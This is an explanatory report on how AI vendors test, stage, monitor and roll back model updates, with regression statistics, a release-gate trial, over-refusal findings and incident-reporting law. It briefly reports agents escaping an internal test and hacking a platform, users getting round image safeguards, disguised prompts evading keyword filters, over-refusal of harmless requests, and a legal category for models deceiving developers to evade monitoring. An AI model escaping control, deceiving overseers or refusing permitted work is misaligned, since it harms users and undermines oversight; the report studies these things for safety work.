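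In July, xAI blamed old code for Grok's praise of Hitler. But days earlier it had publicly instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, so critics doubted that the behavior was entirely accidental. There is no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. More plausibly, the company wanted a more provocative bot and underestimated how far it would go, which would make the incident part accident and part trade-off.

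In the image editor case, the company blames users who worked around its safeguards, while two US states allege that it misled the public about those safeguards. In *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the British regulator to ask why X had not built in the limits from the beginning. X may have overlooked the danger, saved money on safety work or decided to accept the risk. All three would have produced the same images, so testing the product can't show which one happened.

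Settling such a dispute requires records of who approved a change, what warnings they had and when managers learned of the harm. Courts and regulators can demand these records, but users and journalists usually can't. Regulators can also ask for information regularly. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), X has submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. Similar reports on Grok's image safeguards would make it easier to see whether the repairs last.

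### Why these incidents are a biased sample

The five incidents that users or researchers noticed first show that vendors' tests miss some serious faults, but not how often, because the public rarely hears about faults that vendors catch before release. Suppose a vendor produces 1,000 faulty updates, catches 900 of them and publishes 1% of those, or nine. If half of the 100 it missed also become public, there are 59 known faults. The vendor's tests caught only 15% of these, though they caught 90% of all the faults.

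Publishing test results can also make a vendor look worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. One entry, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), classifies the model as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm but had not been reported to do so. The press covered the regression only because Google had published its test results, so a company with a larger regression and no published figures would not appear in the monitor.

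The entry also misreports Google's rise of 4.1 percentage points as 4.1% more unsafe text, an easy mistake when a vendor publishes the change without the rates.

Many of the details in the tables come from accounts that companies chose to publish. Anthropic said in its postmortem that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, so the long list of Claude's faults partly reflects an unusually full report. OpenAI had planned to write more about ChatGPT and people in distress after its next major update, but published earlier because of recent cases of people using it in acute crises. Without those cases, its admission about long conversations might have come later or been less specific.

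Publicity also determines which incidents people know about. A screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler spreads within minutes, while a slight rise in harmful answers gives people nothing to share. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) dates that fault to February 18, around the time the press reported it, rather than to Microsoft's own alert two weeks earlier. Goldman reported that Aim kept EchoLeak secret for months so that Microsoft could fix it first. That was responsible, but it means that any current list of incidents omits flaws that vendors are still fixing.

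Famous failures also get more follow-up. In June 2026, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) still reported gaps in xAI's repairs. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have rechecked the repairs to Claude's serving software, and outsiders would have had trouble doing so. The image editor's repair may well have been worse, but part of the difference in the table comes from how closely people checked each repair.

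The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of updates that caused no trouble. One of the few partial figures available is OpenAI's count of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI withdrew one in five. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from less than 1% to about 72%. OpenAI's count also leaves out smaller updates and changes to prompts, filters and serving software.

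For the same reason, the number of known incidents isn't a sound basis for ranking vendors. A company with six known failures in 600 updates has a failure rate of 1%, while one with a single failure in 20 has a rate of 5%. The first would get far more bad press, and no vendor publishes enough data to show which of the two it resembles.

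## How vendors can test an update, release it in stages and reverse it

Outsiders rarely learn how many updates go well, but a vendor can compare the old and new versions of its product before any customer gets the new one. If it tests both with the same prompts, settings and grading, any difference beyond chance comes from the update.

*RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often the outcome changes. Let g_old(x) be what the old version does with prompt x (such as answer, decline or pass it to a person), and let g_new(x) be what the new version does. The drift is

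D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

or the probability that a prompt gets a different outcome. Suppose that out of 10,000 prompts, the new version refuses 180 that the old one answered and answers 120 that the old one refused. The refusal rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, but D is 3%, and staff know which 300 results to read. The measure misses cases where both versions answer and the new answer is worse, as with GPT-4o's flattery, so the vendor also has to score the answers themselves.

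*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important prompts, including ones that caused past failures. Software reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes, and checks for problems such as weakened refusals rather than for identical wording.

A frozen set of prompts makes versions comparable, but developers get to know it. If they adjust the product until it passes, the score improves even if the product still fails on similar prompts. The vendor therefore also needs held-out prompts, which it hides from the developers. Once developers have read the failures on these prompts and responded to them, they are no longer a fair test either. *RADE* recommends adding fresh prompts for every update. The title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*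 (2026) suggests that there may be no easy way to predict which prompts an update will break.

### How many prompts a test needs

If the old version's violation rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if nothing had changed, the test would still report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. To tell a violation rate of 1.0% from one of 1.5%, the vendor needs

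n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700

prompts per version. On average, the old version would then produce 77 violations and the new one about 116. With only 500 prompts, the averages would be 5 and 7.5, a gap that chance often produces. A rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 prompts per version to detect, while a rise from 1% to 1.25% takes nearly 28,000.

The formula assumes that each version is tested on different prompts. Testing both on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the vendor can ignore prompts that both versions pass or both fail. If the update breaks 0.75% of prompts and fixes 0.25%, about 3,100 prompts are enough to detect the same half-point rise. But if the two versions mostly fail on different prompts, using the same ones for both reduces the number needed by almost nothing.

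Running 770 prompts ten times each shows how reliably the model handles each prompt, which is useful because answers vary. But the repeats don't cover new situations, so they are not a substitute for testing 7,700 different prompts.

### Faults that averages hide

Even a large test can miss a serious fault that affects few requests. If a fault affects a share f of requests and makes them fail d percentage points more often, the overall failure rate rises by f × d. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault makes those requests fail 30 points more often (an invented figure), the overall rate rises by only 0.24 points. In its worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests, which would raise the overall rate by 4.8 points under the same assumption.

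If 1% of requests normally fail, detecting a rise of 0.24 points would take about 30,000 requests before the change and as many after it. On the faulty servers alone, however, 31% would fail, so comparing them with the healthy servers would probably take only a few dozen requests to each group. Vendors should therefore split results by server pool, platform and user group. For Copilot's confidentiality rule, they would also have needed to split them by mail folder.

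Splitting the results into groups creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 fixes this but nearly doubles the number of prompts needed in each group. Vendors can instead rerun only the suspicious groups with new prompts, which takes fewer prompts in total.

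*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that tests aimed at particular kinds of risk found regressions that overall scores had missed. It advises companies that build on a vendor's model, which may be updated without notice, to write down what the model may and may not do, test each kind of risk, and block an update that fails. They can do this only if the vendor lets them stay on the old version in the meantime.

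### What a release gate can and can't stop

A release gate blocks an update unless its test results meet set conditions. Khan and colleagues at Intel tested one in a small trial, reported in *Enmo Safety* in November 2026. They added instructions and filters to Claude Haiku 4.5, then had a second model read its failures and propose changes one at a time. The gate accepted a change only if the share of unsafe answers did not rise, the share of harmless requests refused rose by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of these rates fell.

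The gate accepted two of the seven candidate updates, both of which added lines to the prompt. The first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe answers at 1.1%. The second reduced unsafe answers to zero without changing the refusal rate. Two of the five rejected updates would have raised the unsafe rate to 2.2% and 3.3%.

These percentages depend on very few answers. The gate used about 90 attack prompts and 30 harmless ones, so the first update led to only two fewer refusals and the second to only one fewer unsafe answer. The gate once rejected an update because a platform error had lost one result, so one failure in 89 counted as worse than one in 90.

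Khan and colleagues then tested Haiku and GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that had proposed the changes, on 150 held-out prompts. The gate had measured only how the updates affected Haiku's answers.

| Model and measure | No added guardrails | Before the two updates | After both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unsafe answers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless requests refused | 25.2% | 28.8% | 23.4% |
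| GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe answers | 8.0% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, harmless requests refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with no added guardrails, the final version fixed four of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures and caused 10 new ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. Still, Khan and colleagues found a likely cause. The added lines told the model not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms, which did not include misinformation. Haiku then wrote persuasive political falsehoods that it had refused to write without the added guardrails. The gate's own prompts had not revealed the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex never refused a harmless request in this test, so lines meant to reduce refusals could not help it.

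The researchers responded by running the gate on both models, which later led to the opposite mistake when the gate rejected a redesign because Haiku gave one more unsafe answer than before. On 290 new prompts, the rejected version's unsafe rate was 0.5% for Haiku and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 2.8% and 2.3% with no added guardrails.

A rule that forbids any rise in over-refusal is too sensitive to chance when the test set is small. Vendors would do better to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and approve an update only if the data rule out a larger one. A test with too few prompts would then block the release, which gives the team a reason to collect more data. Vendors should also compare each update with a fixed older version. Otherwise, five updates that each add two percentage points of over-refusal could all pass, leaving the rate ten points higher.

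### Releasing to a few users first

In a canary release, the vendor gives the update to a small share of users first, perhaps 1%, then to 5%, 25% and finally everyone, with a check at each stage. This tests the update on real servers with real requests and limits how many people a fault can harm. The fairest comparison is with users still on the old version, because what people ask changes with the news and the school year.

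A small release stage can easily miss rare harms. If a fault causes a dangerous answer once in 50,000 conversations, a stage of 20,000 conversations has a 67% chance of containing none. The stage would need about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one, and someone would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous.

Some faults also take time to appear. A one-day trial provides little evidence about conversations that last for weeks, and the Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Other faults depend on where the update runs, so a canary release limited to one kind of chip or one platform can't rule them out elsewhere. A canary release also helps only if the vendor measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group first, but mainly measured whether those users liked it.

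A vendor can test an update without exposing users to it by running the new version on copies of recent requests and not showing users its answers. If privacy rules allow it, this is a good way to compare the old and new versions' refusals on realistic prompts. But the test can't show how a conversation would have continued with the new version, because the user replied to the old version's answer.

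### Monitoring the live product

Once everyone has the update, the vendor can keep sending test prompts through every route to the product, which can reveal a faulty server within an hour. It can also grade a sample of the answers users receive. This can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but only if the grader recognises them.

An alarm that is too sensitive soon stops being useful. A check that runs every hour at a 5% significance level would raise about 36 false alarms in a 30-day month. At 0.1% it would raise fewer than one, but it would need a larger fault or more data to detect a problem.

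A filter's block rate is a poor measure of safety. In the Enmo Safety trial, keyword rules flagged 38.7% of attack prompts but only 0.4% after simple disguises, such as replacing letters with similar-looking characters. A monitor that relied on these rules would have shown a sharp drop in attacks. The models also handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones.

The grader can be wrong as well. Khan and colleagues found that their grader had marked a model as obeying a hidden instruction when the model had only mentioned the instruction in a summary. After they corrected this, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no hidden instructions in their next test, with or without the added guardrails. A vendor that changes its grader should regrade a sample of old answers so that it doesn't mistake a change in the grading for a change in the product.

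### Emergency patches and rollbacks

The quickest repair is often a new line in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI added late on the Sunday after its GPT-4o update. Such a line may take minutes to write, but it can affect answers on unrelated subjects, as Anthropic's instruction to be brief did in April 2026. It also doesn't fix the underlying fault, and it may not reach developers who use the model through the API with their own prompts.

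Removing instructions can be just as risky. In one redesign, Khan and colleagues shortened the prompt for requests that their filter considered harmless. The filter missed harmful tasks that the model had refused under the longer prompt, so GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe answers in the gate's test rose from two to eight. Even an emergency patch should therefore pass a short test of the most dangerous requests and some ordinary ones before release, and the full test set soon afterwards.

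A rollback is usually safer than a patch because the vendor already knows how the old version behaves. To be able to roll back, the vendor has to save the weights, system prompt, classifiers, serving code and settings together. If it restores only the old weights and keeps the new prompt and classifiers, the combination may be untested. Khan and colleagues saved every version of their instructions and rules so they could restore an earlier one exactly. A company that serves a large model across many data centres needs to rehearse a rollback to know how long it will take.

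A rollback also removes whatever was good in the update, including any security fixes. It can't withdraw answers people have already read or copied, and it may leave behind notes the faulty version saved in the product's memory feature. It doesn't help if the old version had the same fault, as with GPT-4o. If the fault came with a new feature, the vendor may have to switch the feature off, then retest the repair through every route to the feature, as the later tests of Grok's image editor showed.

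### Over-refusal after a hasty repair

After a harmful answer becomes public, vendors are under pressure to make the product refuse more. The extra refusals mostly affect people with harmless requests, because those requests are far more common. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful. If a stricter filter stops 200 more of these but also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it blocks about 50,000 more harmless requests, or 250 for each additional harmful request it stops. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, but not if they are for rude jokes.

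Hurried safety training can have a similar effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests, and varied how the refusals were written. When each refusal opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", Llama-3.1-8B fully answered only 40% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

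The model answered 65% of the harmless requests when its training examples explained the danger but left out the stock phrase, and 75% when each explanation also named the act in question. Compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly, from 2% in both test sets to 4% in one and 5% in the other. Kim and Kim think the stock phrase leads a model to associate refusal with alarming words rather than harmful aims. A vendor that adds a batch of nearly identical refusals after an incident could cause the same problem.

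Stricter instructions don't always make a product safer overall. Khan and colleagues removed or reworded lines that encouraged models to complete requests the filter had not flagged. On four models, the overall rate of unsafe answers did not change significantly, but refusals of harmless tasks involving software tools rose by 4 to 28 percentage points. The new wording did help against disguised attacks, reducing the share of harmful tasks completed from 16% to zero on one of the two models tested and from 28% to 8% on the other.

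Vendors therefore need to test each repair with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If there is no time to do this before an emergency restriction, they can set a date to review the restriction. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with very strict biology filters in June 2026 and did not loosen them substantially until August.

### Incidents that vendors must report

Laws now require vendors to report some incidents, but only a narrow range of them.

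California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
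- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

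The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without names.

None of the ten incidents from the previous section would clearly fit this definition, even if the law had applied to all of them. The flattery, hate speech, broken code and exposed emails caused no known injuries or damage on the required scale. Grok's sexualised images of children were a grave failure, but they don't fit any of the four categories. The Raine lawsuit concerns a death, but a chatbot that gives harmful answers to its user may not count as a "loss of control".

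SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A small edit to a system prompt or a change to the serving software might not require a report, although either can cause a serious regression.

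In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that California law might not have required OpenAI to report the hack. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and for the fourth, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. At a hearing in August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI, which had disclosed the incident voluntarily, has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

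New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena would rather base reporting on how much an incident reveals, so that unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards would count before anyone was hurt. They argue that current reports are short enough for the law to require many more of them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also calls on California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A wider reporting duty would need a limit, or vendors might have to report every jailbreak.

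The EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They include any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A suicide linked to a chatbot's answers could qualify, and so might sexualised images of real people if they breached those rules.

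Neither law requires a vendor to report a regression as an incident if the vendor measures it before it causes harm. Google would not have had to report the rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations as an incident in California or the EU.
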